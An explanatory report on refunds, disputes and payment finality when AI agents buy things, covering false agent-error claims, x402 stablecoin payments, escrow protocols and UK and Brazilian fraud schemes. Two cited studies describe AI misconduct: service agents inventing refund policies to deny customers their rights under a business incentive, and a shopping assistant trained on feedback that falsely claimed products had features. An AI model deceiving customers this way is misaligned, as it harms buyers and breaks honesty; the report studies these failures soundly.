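Nobody appears to have published a dispute rate for agent orders. Even a card network's private figures would be incomplete, because most agent orders are so recent that users can still dispute them. A user whose agent bought something on 28 November 2026 can typically dispute it until late March 2027.

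### Why "my agent did it" is hard to disprove

A shop can use a tracking record to answer a false claim that a parcel never arrived, but it has no such record to answer a false claim that an agent made a mistake. If a user disputes the purchase of a monitor that arrived and works, the dispute is about what the user asked for, and the user is the main witness. The claim is also plausible, because agents are known to make mistakes. Running the agent again on the same request would show at most how often it makes that mistake, not whether it made it this time.

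A dishonest user can also plan ahead. She might ask the agent for "something good for my desk", keep the monitor it buys if she likes it, and blame the agent if she doesn't. Or she could order the monitor herself and later claim that the agent did.

A signed intent record would rule out some of these stories. A user who approved a list containing the M27-B can't easily claim she had forbidden it. But if she asked for a monitor that works with her laptop, she could still claim to own a different laptop, and the bank can't check which one she owns.

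In its protection scheme for sellers, PayPal considers whether the customer authorised the payment and whether the item arrived, but not the AI's intent or behaviour. Blaming an agent therefore doesn't help a buyer's claim, whether the buyer is lying or the agent really did buy the wrong thing.

### How false claims hurt honest users

Suppose a bank decides to refund agent errors and receives 1,000 claims, of which 900 are honest and 100 are false. It asks each customer for a record of their conversation with the agent. Of the honest customers, 80% can produce a convincing record, while the rest have deleted it or worded their request badly. Of the dishonest customers, 30% produce a convincing fake. These numbers are invented.

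If h is the share of honest claims in the queue, the share of honest claims among those that pass the check is

0.8h / (0.8h + 0.3(1 − h)).

With h = 0.9, this is 96%. Most of the claims that fail are also honest, with 180 from honest customers and 70 from dishonest ones. A bank that pays whenever a claim is more likely honest than false should therefore pay all 1,000.

Now suppose that word gets around and false claims multiply, while the 900 honest customers behave exactly as before.

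| | 100 false claims | 900 false claims | 3,600 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest share of the queue | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Honest share of claims that pass | 96% | 73% | 40% |
| Honest share of claims that fail | 72% | 22% | 7% |
| Claims the bank should pay | All | Those that pass | None |
| Honest customers refused | 0 | 180 | 900 |

With 3,600 false claims, most convincing records are now fakes, so even a customer with a convincing record gets nothing. If the bank had a better check that only 5% of dishonest customers could pass, 80% of the passing claims would be honest, and the bank could pay the 720 honest customers who passed. If forging became so easy that dishonest customers passed as often as honest ones, the check would not help the bank tell honest claims from false ones.

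Banks currently behave as if most claims were honest. According to Escalent, almost 90% of disputes end in the consumer's favour. Banks also have a commercial reason to be generous, because many see customers use a card more after winning a dispute.

### Forged evidence in Chinese online shopping

Evidence for some kinds of claim is already easy to forge. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 people who had handled refund disputes. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for shopping platforms, including one who had worked for both. Chinese shoppers mostly pay the platform from a bank account or mobile wallet, so the platform, rather than a card issuer, usually settles disputes.

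The interviewees described photos edited with AI to show mould on durians, cracks in shoes and a phone case snapped in half. One merchant had seen the same altered photo used against four shops. Platform chatbots sometimes mistook the edits for real quality problems and issued a refund before the merchant could examine anything.

Merchants responded by asking for more angles or a video, checking the image file's hidden data and showing the pictures to colleagues. Several admitted that they often couldn't tell whether the pictures were genuine. Fighting a claim could also cost more than it was worth. A fruit seller, for example, made about one yuan ($0.14) per order, too little to justify reporting a dishonest customer to the regulator. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that proving their case cost them far more than making a claim cost the customer.

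These interviews can't show how common the fraud is, because Zhang and colleagues spoke to no fraudsters and relied on people's memories, and some of the customers merchants suspected may have been honest. But fraudsters could easily use the same methods to make false claims about agent errors. A conversation with an agent is only text, which is easier to fake than a mouldy durian, and one platform worker had already seen forged messages in which a merchant agreed to a refund.

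### Refunds without returns

Fake photos were so profitable in China partly because buyers could often keep the goods. Pinduoduo began granting refunds without returns in 2021, and Douyin, Taobao and JD.com had similar rules by the end of 2023. This makes sense for a cheap bag of fruit, which costs more to return than it is worth, but it also made refunds extremely easy to get. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that the platform basically approved such requests automatically up to 20 yuan, or just under $3.

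Platforms used refunds without returns to attract shoppers, but merchants bore most of the cost. Many merchants complained of abuse, and some sued customers over tiny sums. Taobao began intervening less against highly rated shops in August 2024. In April 2025, Chinese media reported that the main platforms would stop forcing merchants to give such refunds to buyers who had received the goods, and would let merchants decide.

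Abuse was probably not the only reason, since regulators were also worried about the pressure platforms put on small merchants. Refunds without returns didn't disappear, though. Zhang and colleagues still list them as an option on all five Chinese platforms in their 2026 comparison, and their interviewees describe merchants who feel unable to refuse.

The EU's right of withdrawal is also generous, yet it has lasted much longer. The buyer doesn't need to prove anything, so she has no reason to fake a photo, and she has to return the goods, so she can't keep them for free. The Chinese experience is therefore mainly evidence against letting buyers keep both the goods and the money at the merchant's expense. Purchasing agents would make that arrangement even riskier, because a buyer could lie about what she had asked for instead of having to fake a photo of a defect.

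### Claims filed by software

An agent that can buy a monitor can probably also fill in a dispute form. This would help honest users, many of whom never claim because it takes too long. In the earlier example of the correction chain, users claimed half of what they could, and 17% of errors were corrected. If software raised the share claimed to 95% and nothing else changed, 32% of errors would be corrected.

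Making claims easier seems to produce more of them. US banks that let customers file disputes online or in an app told Datos that this increased the number of disputes by 30% to 40%. Presumably, some of the additional claims were honest ones that customers would otherwise not have filed.

Software also makes it worthwhile to file false claims that have little chance of success. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to file a false claim for $15 and values her time at $20 an hour. Filing costs her $5, so she needs a 1-in-3 chance of winning to break even. If software files the same claim for 10 cents, a 1-in-150 chance is enough. PayPal warns that AI systems may file chargebacks automatically, including false claims of non-delivery, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

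Small claims are the obvious target because merchants and financial institutions have little reason to contest them. A merchant that spends $82 defending a $15 sale loses money even if it wins. The financial institutions that Datos interviewed wrote off disputes worth $17.90 on average instead of pursuing them. Merchants can automate their replies too, but if they refund every claim below a fixed amount, people who file in bulk will soon discover the amount and stay below it.

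### Service agents that mislead customers

Sellers also use AI to answer customers, and a service agent can cheat an honest buyer by falsely telling her she has no right to a refund. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether AI models do this when it benefits the company. The researchers wrote 112 cases in eight areas, including shop refunds, airline refunds and subscription cancellations. A real law or company policy entitled the customer to what she wanted in 64 of the cases, and the company was right to refuse in the other 48.

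A wrong answer might come from ignorance, so the researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They counted lies only in cases where the model had answered correctly and the customer was entitled to the remedy. The model then talked to a simulated customer for up to ten turns under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, it had no reason to mislead her.
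- In the incentive condition, it had a private business goal, such as keeping refunds low, but no instruction to lie.
- In the instructed condition, it had orders to deny the customer's right and invent an explanation.

Another AI model judged the conversations and had to quote the false statement whenever it recorded a lie. Averaged over 18 models, the lying rate was about 24% to 25% with an incentive and 69% under instruction. In the control condition, no model with a reported figure lied in more than 2.1% of cases. A typical lie was an invented policy, for example that the shop doesn't refund opened packages to the original card.

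When the models had an incentive to lie but no instruction to, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. GPT-5.5 didn't lie even when instructed to. The honesty of some models does little to protect customers, because the seller chooses the model.

Some of the lies concerned side issues, such as an invented fee or deadline, and the model later mentioned the remedy the customer was owed. Counting only conversations in which the model never mentioned the remedy lowers the incentive rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with the necessary records. The tests also used simulated customers and prompts written to create a conflict of interest, so they don't show how often real shops' service agents lie.

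A distrustful simulated customer detected 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most under an incentive, while a trusting one detected only 32%. The customer was an AI model that could look up the policy. This suggests that a purchasing agent could protect its user by reading the written policy every time instead of believing the seller's agent. A user who believes a lie will probably never file a claim, so her case won't appear in statistics on refused refunds.

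### What countermeasures cost honest users

A bank can check how often a customer has disputed purchases. Escalent found that 20% of US issuers don't track this, mostly because they don't want to inconvenience customers. Agent users may look like cheats on this measure. If an agent makes 200 purchases a year and gets 2% wrong, its user has four honest complaints, compared with 0.4 for someone with the same error rate who buys 20 things. Counting claims per order rather than per year would be fairer.

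New customers have no history. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that platforms directly approve a normal account's first few refund requests, which encourages cheats to open new accounts. But distrusting new accounts would hurt honest newcomers. Shops could share customer histories to catch repeat offenders, though a customer wrongly accused once could then be distrusted at every shop. About a third of the interviewees also thought privacy rules were an obstacle to shared databases.

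**Limits per account.** Suppose a bank refunds at most three agent errors a year. If errors occur independently, the user with 200 purchases has a 57% chance of exceeding the limit, while the user with 20 has a chance below 0.1%. The limit is therefore most likely to affect the people who delegate most. A limit on the total amount refunded would protect the bank more directly, but one mistaken laptop purchase could use it up.

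Some merchants block customers who file chargebacks. An agent that shops widely could get its user banned from several shops before she realised anything was wrong. Mastercard notes that automated fraud protection can also stop a customer from resubscribing to a service after she disputes a charge by mistake.

**Proof of return.** Making buyers send the goods back removes most of the profit from a false claim. The monitor buyer spends $15 on postage and some time, which is reasonable for a $280 refund. Requiring a return makes no sense for a $10 item or for food. Buyers can also get around the requirement. Merchants in the Chinese study described customers who returned counterfeits, or who posted the parcel and then had the courier redirect it back to them. A shop can prevent this by inspecting the goods before it pays the refund, but then honest customers wait longer for their money.

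One defence is to require more evidence. Videos from several angles are harder to fake than a single photo, but a customer who has already thrown away her mouldy fruit can't film it. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting unique codes or random patterns in the packaging, so that a photo has to show the right parcel. That would help against invented defects, but not against false claims that the agent made a mistake, because in those cases the parcel in the photo is genuine. To check such a claim, the bank would need the user's original instruction, so an honest user would have to hand over a private conversation to recover $280.

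**Contacting the shop first.** Escalent reports that customers go straight to their bank in 75% of disputes, although merchants resolve three quarters of the complaints they receive. Banks could therefore avoid many disputes by sending customers to the shop first. But the shop's service agent might then wrongly tell a customer that she has no valid claim. The bank could reduce this risk by showing her the shop's written policy before she contacts the shop, and by extending her dispute deadline while she waits for an answer.

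## Payments and purchases that cannot be reversed

A shop that loses money to false claims has a reason to prefer payments that cannot be reversed. Most bank transfers become final quickly, and so do payments in stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. If an agent uses one of these payment methods to buy the wrong monitor, its user has no chargeback. She gets her money back only if the recipient agrees to return it or some other scheme covers her loss.

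For some purchases, a refund isn't enough, because it leaves the most important effects in place.

### A stablecoin payment, step by step

In May 2025, the US cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved for online payments in the 1990s but that then went almost unused.

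Suppose the monitor buyer's agent wants to check which ports a monitor has and finds a data service that charges 2 cents per product. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a payment works, and *Exact Scheme*, part of the x402 specification, lists the checks in step 4.

1. The agent asks the service's server for the data.
2. The server replies with the code 402, its price, its blockchain address and the tokens it accepts.
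3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move 2 cents of USDC, the main stablecoin on x402, to the seller. The authorisation is valid for a limited time and contains a number that makes it usable only once.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes the payment for the seller, checks the signature, balance, amount and dates, and simulates the transfer.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract, a program on the blockchain that records who owns the tokens. The contract moves the 2 cents directly to the seller.
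6. The server sends the agent the data and a payment confirmation.

Settlement takes about a second, and nothing in the sequence allows a reversal. Unlike a card authorisation, which only reserves credit, the authorisation in x402 is the instruction that moves the money. The facilitator never holds the funds, so it has nothing to return. Once the seller has the tokens, only the seller can sign a transfer returning them. The payer can cancel her authorisation before the facilitator uses it, but she has a second or two at most to do so. The company that issues USDC can freeze an address, for example under a court order, but a freeze doesn't return the money.

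Coinbase's *FAQ* describes these payments as irreversible once executed and says that a seller who wants to refund a buyer sends a new transfer. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a proposal for managing payments across several rails, similarly treats a refund as a new transaction linked to the first. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a newer system built by Stripe and Tempo, doesn't define a refund procedure, according to MPP's *Refunds*. In all these systems, the seller decides whether the user gets her money back.

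There is also no pause in which a person could step in. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) points out that the agent signs the payment and the facilitator submits it, with no confirmation step or review queue.

### How much money moves through x402

Very little money is at risk so far. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. They collected the data on 3 August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. Stripe recorded roughly 30 times that amount in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

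Even the small totals for x402 payments overstate how much AI agents buy. Hodge found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Using a loose and a strict test of whether the payer behaved like an AI agent, Hodge estimated that agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the remainder, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. The strict test may miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly.

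Ling and colleagues found that 54% of the payment value on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 was fictitious, because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money circulated in a closed loop. They could confirm that only $187,861 went to a service they could name, although up to $20.3 million might have been genuine. Faking activity is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees.

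Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure, but it counts all August payments on five blockchains that used the same kind of signature as x402. Of that money, 88% went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains and is unrelated to shopping.

Most x402 purchases are too small for a refund to matter. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarises data from the research firm Chainalysis, reports that 87% of payments were between 0.01 and 10 cents. Agents mainly bought answers from AI models and access to data. Card payments would be impractical at that size because Stripe's standard US fee includes a fixed 30 cents. Investigating a dispute over 2 cents would also cost a bank far more than the payment was worth.

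Small payments can still add up if an agent gets stuck in a loop. Bitquery found one wallet that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at about 0.7 cents each, or roughly $92,000 in total. Nothing shows that these payments were mistakes, but a faulty agent could behave the same way, and no single payment would look large enough to stop.

### Bank transfers and wires

An agent is more likely to use a bank transfer than x402 to buy something expensive. In the US, two systems called FedNow and RTP move money between bank accounts within seconds, at any hour, and the payer can't cancel a payment after her bank has sent it. Wires, which are common for large sums, also become final once the money reaches the receiving bank. The payer's bank can ask for a return, but a shop that has already posted the monitor has little reason to agree. (Businesses have the narrow rule on erroneous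 payment orders in Article 4A.)

The euro area's instant transfers take at most 10 seconds. If the payer's bank sends a payment twice or makes a technical error, it has 10 business days to recall the money. If the payer gave the wrong amount or account number, her bank can only pass on a request to return the money, and the recipient may refuse. The same probably applies if an agent orders two transfers for one monitor, because the bank carried out both orders correctly.

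Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. This check can catch a payment to the wrong shop, but it can't detect that an agent has ordered the wrong monitor.

### Reimbursement for fraud in the UK and Brazil

Governments have sometimes added protection to final payments because of fraud. The UK and Brazil did this in different ways.

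In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by pretending to be their landlord. Because the victim authorised the payment, the ordinary refund for unauthorised payments doesn't apply. UK banks have had to reimburse most victims since 7 October 2024. This requirement covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities that send money between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, or CHAPS, which handles large transfers.

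The victim has 13 months from the last fraudulent payment to claim. Her bank normally has five business days to refund her, or up to 35 if it needs more information. It refunds up to £85,000 and can deduct an excess of up to £100 unless she is vulnerable. The bank that received the money then pays half of the refund. The victim's bank can refuse the claim if she took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning.

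The Payment Systems Regulator, which designed the scheme, reported that banks returned £112 million in its first nine months, or 88% of the losses in eligible cases. In 2023, when much of this reimbursement was voluntary, victims got back about 62% of all their losses to this kind of fraud. The two percentages cover somewhat different cases, but the share reimbursed probably did rise.

Under the UK scheme, the two banks bear the loss. The payment is not reversed, and the criminal may still have the money. The same approach could in principle cover a stablecoin payment if some company were willing or obliged to pay.

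Brazil tries to recover the original money instead. Pix, an instant payment system run by its central bank, has had a special return mechanism since November 2021. A victim has 80 days to report a fraudulent payment. The victim's bank alerts the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever is left in the account, up to the disputed amount. The banks have seven days to assess the case, and if they find fraud, they return the frozen money within 96 hours. The recipient's bank also watches the account for 90 days in case more money arrives.

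In the mechanism's early years, victims got back less than a tenth of what they claimed, because criminals usually move the money to another account within minutes. Since February 2026, banks have had to trace the money through further accounts, which should help, but they still can't return money that a criminal has withdrawn as cash.

### Whether an agent's misreading could qualify

Neither scheme would help the monitor buyer. The UK scheme applies only if somebody deceived the payer, and it excludes disputes with a genuine seller over goods or services. Brazil's mechanism excludes commercial disagreements and payments sent to the wrong person by mistake. It does cover operational failures in a bank's systems, so a customer might have a claim if her bank's agent paid twice because of a technical fault. An agent confusing two ports probably wouldn't count as an operational failure.

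A fake shop that deceives the agent is a harder case. In Brazil, the banks ask whether the payment was fraudulent, so it may not matter whether the criminal fooled a person or a program. The UK rules describe a consumer who was deceived into paying. If the user never saw the fake shop, her bank might argue that nobody deceived her. She could answer that the agent was acting for her, so deceiving it amounted to deceiving her. Or she could claim that she never authorised the payment, which would raise the arguments about consent again. It would also be hard to call her grossly negligent for ignoring a warning that only the agent saw.

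Extending these schemes to ordinary agent errors would create new problems. Making a bank pay half is partly justified when it has opened an account for a criminal, because it has arguably failed to check its customer properly. That justification doesn't apply when the customer is an honest monitor shop, since the bank has done nothing wrong. Brazil's freeze would be even less suitable, because the shop could lose access to $280 after it had paid for and posted the monitor.

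### Adding refunds to stablecoins

Developers have started to build escrow for stablecoins, so that money waits in a contract until certain conditions are met. The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, copies the stages of a card payment. For a $280 monitor, its operations are:

- **Authorise:** the contract takes $280 from the buyer and holds it until a fixed expiry time.
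- **Capture:** the contract pays the shop, minus any agreed fee.
- **Void:** the money returns to the buyer before capture, for example because the monitor is out of stock.
- **Reclaim:** the buyer takes the money back herself if the hold expires before capture.
- **Refund:** the buyer gets money back after capture, as long as the refund deadline hasn't passed. The money can come from the shop or from whoever runs the payment.

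A sixth operation, charge, combines authorisation and capture. An operator triggers every operation except reclaim. The operator can be a shopping platform, a payment company or another program. Reclaim protects the buyer if the operator disappears, but it doesn't help her once the shop has the money.

*Add authCapture scheme specification* (2026), a proposal by a pseudonymous developer, A1igator, added this escrow to x402. The project accepted it in May, after a long discussion about who would decide on refunds. One reviewer asked how a client could request a refund and what would happen in a dispute. A1igator replied that the underlying protocol left these questions to each implementation. The reviewer suggested making the facilitator the operator, so that every client would know how to proceed. A1igator objected that this would give the facilitator too much power and rule out independent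 arbiters.

A buyer's agent may therefore know that a payment is refundable without knowing who can approve a refund or how to ask for one. A1igator was working on an extension to supply that information.

### Matching the payment to the order

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, draft of 31 August 2026) proposes rules for using such an escrow with ordinary shops, airlines and service firms. It points out that a shop already reserves stock for a limited time and that the escrow has its own expiry time. If the two times don't match, the shop might send the monitor just as the buyer reclaims her money.

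They solve this with a third deadline, after which the shop may no longer commit to the order:

commit deadline + margin < escrow expiry ≤ stock reservation expiry − clock difference

Suppose the shop reserves the monitor until 18:00:00 and the clocks may differ by 30 seconds. The escrow must then expire by 17:59:30. The shop has to commit more than four minutes before that: 60 seconds for the operator to submit the capture, 120 for the blockchain to include it, say 30 for it to become final, and another 30 for the clocks. The deadline to commit is therefore 17:55:30. After that, the software will not confirm the order, even though the monitor is still reserved.

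An outage could still delay the capture until after the escrow expires. The buyer could then reclaim her money even though the shop had already confirmed the order. In that case the operator pays the shop, because the operator chose the margin and runs the system that failed.

The proposal also specifies who has to confirm delivery before the seller gets paid:

| Level | What triggers the payment | Time to challenge it | Typical purchases |
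|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A result that the blockchain can verify | None | Blockchain assets, some digital goods |
| Data commitment | A signed receipt from the operator's software, based on the seller's records | Short, for example 24 hours | Posted goods, confirmed appointments, travel |
| Attested | The seller's signed statement | Medium, for example 72 hours | On-site services, custom orders, invoices |
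| Subjective | The buyer's approval or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

A monitor would normally fall under data commitment. The signed receipt shows what the shop's system reported, but Mohammadkhani and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the courier received a parcel. The shop is paid when it confirms shipment. If the buyer has 24 hours from then to challenge the payment, the time will probably run out before the monitor arrives. The buyer would also have to show that the records were false, so a challenge would fail if they correctly described the wrong monitor.

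The buyer can still ask for a refund later, for at least 30 days by default, but the shop's rules determine the amount. If those rules make the sale final, she gets nothing back, like a card user who has lost a dispute.

The proposal would help her more if the shop accepted the return but had run out of money. The refund would come first from the shop's payout account, then from a reserve and any earnings the operator hadn't yet released. If these weren't enough, the operator would pay the rest. To limit this risk, the operator caps the value of sales each seller can have that are still refundable and not covered by the seller's own reserves.

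*TessPay*, a variant that Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) call "Verify-then-Pay", keeps the money in escrow until the system has verified evidence that an agent completed its task. The evidence might come from secure hardware or from several independent services that confirm the same fact. For an online purchase, Goenka et al. suggest an order receipt, but an agent that bought the wrong monitor would also have a valid receipt.

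An escrow could instead require the buyer's approval before the shop gets paid. She could then reject the monitor if the port was missing, but she could also reject a suitable monitor because she had seen a cheaper one. Telling the two cases apart would again depend on what she had asked for.

### What locked funds cost

Holding the money until the buyer is satisfied protects her better than paying the seller first and relying on a promised refund. A1igator agreed with the x402 reviewer on this, but pointed out that merchants would have to wait for their money even if they rarely gave refunds.

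Suppose a shop sells 100 monitors a day at $280, and the escrow holds each payment for 14 days. At any time, the escrow holds $392,000 of the shop's revenue. If the shop borrows that amount at 10% a year, the interest comes to about $1.07 per monitor. The shop could afford this if it earns $40 on each sale, as in the earlier example, but a small shop may not be able to borrow $392,000.

Shorter holds cost less but end before the buyer has tried the product. A1igator also mentions lending out the money while it is in escrow. The interest would offset some of the cost, but the buyer's refund would depend on borrowers repaying their loans.

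Mohammadkhani and colleagues also propose paying vetted sellers at once and putting a percentage of each sale into a reserve for refunds. A 5% reserve would hold $14 from each monitor sale, enough to fully refund one sale in 20. It would run out if one faulty agent had bought the same wrong monitor for most of the shop's customers.

### Evidence from live use

The Commerce Payments Protocol has moved beyond the prototype stage. Bitquery found 168,506 authorisations in the protocol's merchant escrow on Base in August 2026. Merchants captured almost all of them. There were 109 voided payments and 70 refunds, or about 4 refunds per 10,000 captures.

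Bitquery takes the low refund rate as a sign that buyers keep what they buy. But US shoppers return roughly 19% of online purchases by value, so these merchants may sell things that people rarely return, or pay refunds outside the contract. The data are good evidence that the contract can process payments at scale. They don't show whether any of the buyers were AI agents, so they provide almost no evidence of how the contract handles agents' mistakes.

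The x402 version is less mature. Its developers tested a working example on Base. A1igator's *authCapture EVM Scheme* (2026) would add it to a widely used programming toolkit, but was still awaiting approval in May. Mohammadkhani and colleagues had no measurements from a live system when they published their draft. They plan to start with one seller and one currency, and to run thousands of simulated orders with deliberate faults, such as lost messages and an operator that crashes before capture.

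### Effects that a refund leaves in place

A refund would cover the monitor buyer's loss, apart from some postage and time. For other purchases, refunding the price would leave most of the loss uncovered.

**Personal data.** Suppose an agent shops for travel insurance and sends the user's medical history to five insurers. She can cancel the policy the agent buys and get her premium back, but the insurers still have her history. Under EU and UK data protection law, she can ask them to delete it, and they normally have to tell anyone they shared it with about the request. But they may keep what they need for legal reasons, and deletion cannot recover a copy that has already leaked. The agent can send the history before it pays for anything, so a check at the point of payment would come too late.

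**Missed events and sold-out seats.** An agent might book a user's concert ticket for Friday instead of Saturday. If the venue refunds the $90 ticket but only $240 resale tickets remain for Saturday, the mistake costs her $150. If no Saturday tickets remain, or she notices the mistake too late to buy one, she misses the concert even if the venue refunds her.

**Services already performed.** A refund doesn't restore a tree that a gardener cut down by mistake, or photos that may have been lost when a repair shop reset a phone. In both cases there is usually some time between the booking and the work, so asking the user to confirm again just before the work starts could still let her catch the agent's error.

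**Harmful products.** A user with a nut allergy asks for a snack without nuts, and the agent buys one that contains them. She can return the unopened packet for a $6 refund. If she eats the snack, she may end up in hospital, and compensation can pay for her treatment but can't undo the reaction. Eating the snack is the irreversible step, so a clear warning on delivery could still prevent the harm, although not ordering it would be safer.

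A refund does not cancel contracts that the buyer has made with other people because of the purchase. Suppose an agent reserves a wedding venue for the wrong weekend, and the couple hire a caterer and a photographer for the same date. When they discover the mistake, the venue returns the couple's deposit, but the caterer and photographer still have valid contracts and may have turned down other work. The longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more agreements may depend on it.

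Letting people cancel bets, bids and trades afterwards would defeat their purpose. Suppose a user's agent places a $100 bet with a 50% chance of winning another $100. If she could blame the agent and cancel whenever she lost, she would gain $50 per bet on average at the bookmaker's expense. Auction bids create a similar problem, because other bidders may have left by the time the winner withdraws.

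Stock exchanges sometimes cancel trades made in obvious error, but only within narrow limits. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm traded 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The other traders had dealt in good faith, and many had presumably made further trades based on those deals, so cancelling all of Knight's trades would have shifted the loss to them.

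### Which actions need approval first

An agent can safely make a purchase first and correct it later only if the money can be recovered and the effects of the purchase can be undone. Users can then usually rely on correction, provided they notice mistakes in time.

If a purchase has a permanent effect, the agent should get approval even when the seller offers a full refund. It should ask before the irreversible step, which may come before the payment (sending medical data) or long after it (cutting down a tree). The request also has to specify what will be permanently changed. For tree removal, it has to show which tree the agent chose, not just "gardening, $400".

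If only the money is at risk, whether the agent should ask first depends more on the amount. Asking about every 2-cent data purchase would make the agent useless, so it makes more sense to cap total spending and require approval for large purchases. If neither the payment nor the purchase's effects can be reversed, the agent should ask first unless the stakes are trivial.

A purchase can also move between cells of the table over time. A hotel room with free cancellation until Thursday belongs in the top left cell on Wednesday and in the bottom right cell once the trip is over.

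| | The effect can be undone | The effect can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **The money can usually come back** | Returnable monitor bought by card; hotel room that is still free to cancel. **No approval needed.** | Insurance application that reveals medical history; refundable service such as tree felling; food for someone with an allergy. **Approval before the irreversible step.** |
| **The money usually can't come back** | Final-sale monitor; duplicate bank transfer to a seller; data bought through x402. **Approval above a set amount, and a cap on the total.** | Bet; large share trade; winning auction bid; non-refundable ticket for a one-off event. **Approval every time, unless the stakes are trivial.** |

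## Whether disputes and refunds correct the agents themselves

A refund makes up for the monitor buyer's loss, but her agent may confuse the same two ports again, for her or for somebody else. To correct the agent, its provider has to learn of the mistake, find the cause and change the software, but the provider often never hears about the refund.

### Who hears about a refund or a dispute

As Stanford University describes, chargebacks and bank requests for order documents pass through the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank to the merchant. This process doesn't include the agent provider.

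The merchant doesn't learn much either. According to Amazon Pay's *Resolving disputes*, its chargeback emails give the order numbers, date, amount, card type, dispute type and reason code. If a merchant forwarded this email to the agent provider, the provider would learn that somebody disputed $280 under a certain code. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* says the networks have no category of evidence for how an agent interpreted its instructions or why it chose one product over another.

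A return usually involves only the user and the shop. Stripe's *Handle orders from agents* tells sellers that their existing refund process works without changes for agent orders, so nothing in the process prompts them to contact the agent's provider.

Commerce protocols have a channel for reporting these outcomes to the agent. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to notify ChatGPT when the status of a refund or chargeback changes. But in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API*, a refund has fields only for the amount and whether the money went back to the card or became store credit, not for the reason.

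Google's protocol, UCP, lets shops send more detail. Under its *Order Capability*, a shop can label an event as a refund, return or dispute and add an optional description such as "Defective item". The description is empty in the sample message in Shopify's *Order webhooks*. Shopify notifies agents of refunds, returns, exchanges and cancellations, but doesn't mention disputes. It also advises agents to discard order data they no longer need for active purchases. A provider that follows this advice may no longer have the data to investigate a complaint that arrives months later.

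Most agent orders don't use these channels. About a fifth of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a protocol in late November. In March 2026, OpenAI removed Instant Checkout, ChatGPT's original buying feature, at least temporarily, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. If an agent orders through a shop's ordinary web pages, the shop may not know which company to notify, or even that an agent placed the order.

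The user is probably the provider's best source. If she tells her agent that the monitor has the wrong port and asks it to arrange a return, the provider has her original request, the agent's log and the complaint in one place. But if she uses the return form on the shop's website, she has no particular reason to tell the agent about the problem.

### What the provider can learn from them

Even if a provider heard about every refund, it would hear late. Suppose the agent orders the monitor on 1 December, it arrives on the 4th, the user posts it back on the 12th and the shop refunds her on the 20th. The provider learns of the mistake nearly three weeks after the order. If she instead waits until the end of the 120-day period to dispute the charge, it will be late March, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

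A misleading reason code can also lead the provider to look for the wrong fault. An engineer who reads "fraud" will check whether somebody stole the user's login rather than how the agent reads port data.

Users don't report errors they don't notice, so those errors never reach the provider. If the provider set its priorities by complaints, it would work mostly on purchases of the wrong item, even if overpricing, which users are less likely to notice, were far more common.

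Ordinary returns make agent errors harder to see. Suppose people return 15% of what they buy online for all sorts of reasons, and a new version of the agent raises this to 16%. The provider would need roughly 10,000 orders from each version to be reasonably sure that the increase wasn't due to chance, and it still wouldn't know which returns the agent had caused.

Refunds are much more informative about a fault that repeatedly affects the same product. If 12 of the first 20 buyers return the M27-B, when three would be normal, the provider can see without statistics that something is wrong. It can read the 12 requests, find that they all mention the same kind of laptop, and correct the port data.

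### Training on refunds and complaints

A provider could also use refunds to train the agent directly, by rewarding purchases that users keep and penalising those they return. No one appears to have published an experiment that does this with a purchasing agent. But researchers have trained shopping assistants on users' ratings, and companies have trained chatbots on users' reactions, with results that should make a provider cautious.

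Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two small open models to advise shoppers. The assistant could see the features of three products, while a simulated shopper had to ask about them before choosing one or none. A larger model played the shopper and judged which of two conversations it preferred. Liang and colleagues then scored the shopper's decision:

- 0 if she bought nothing
- −1 if the product failed her requirement
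- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

When the shopper gave feedback right after the conversation, training raised her satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. The assistant had learned to make products sound better than they were. For example, it told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did.

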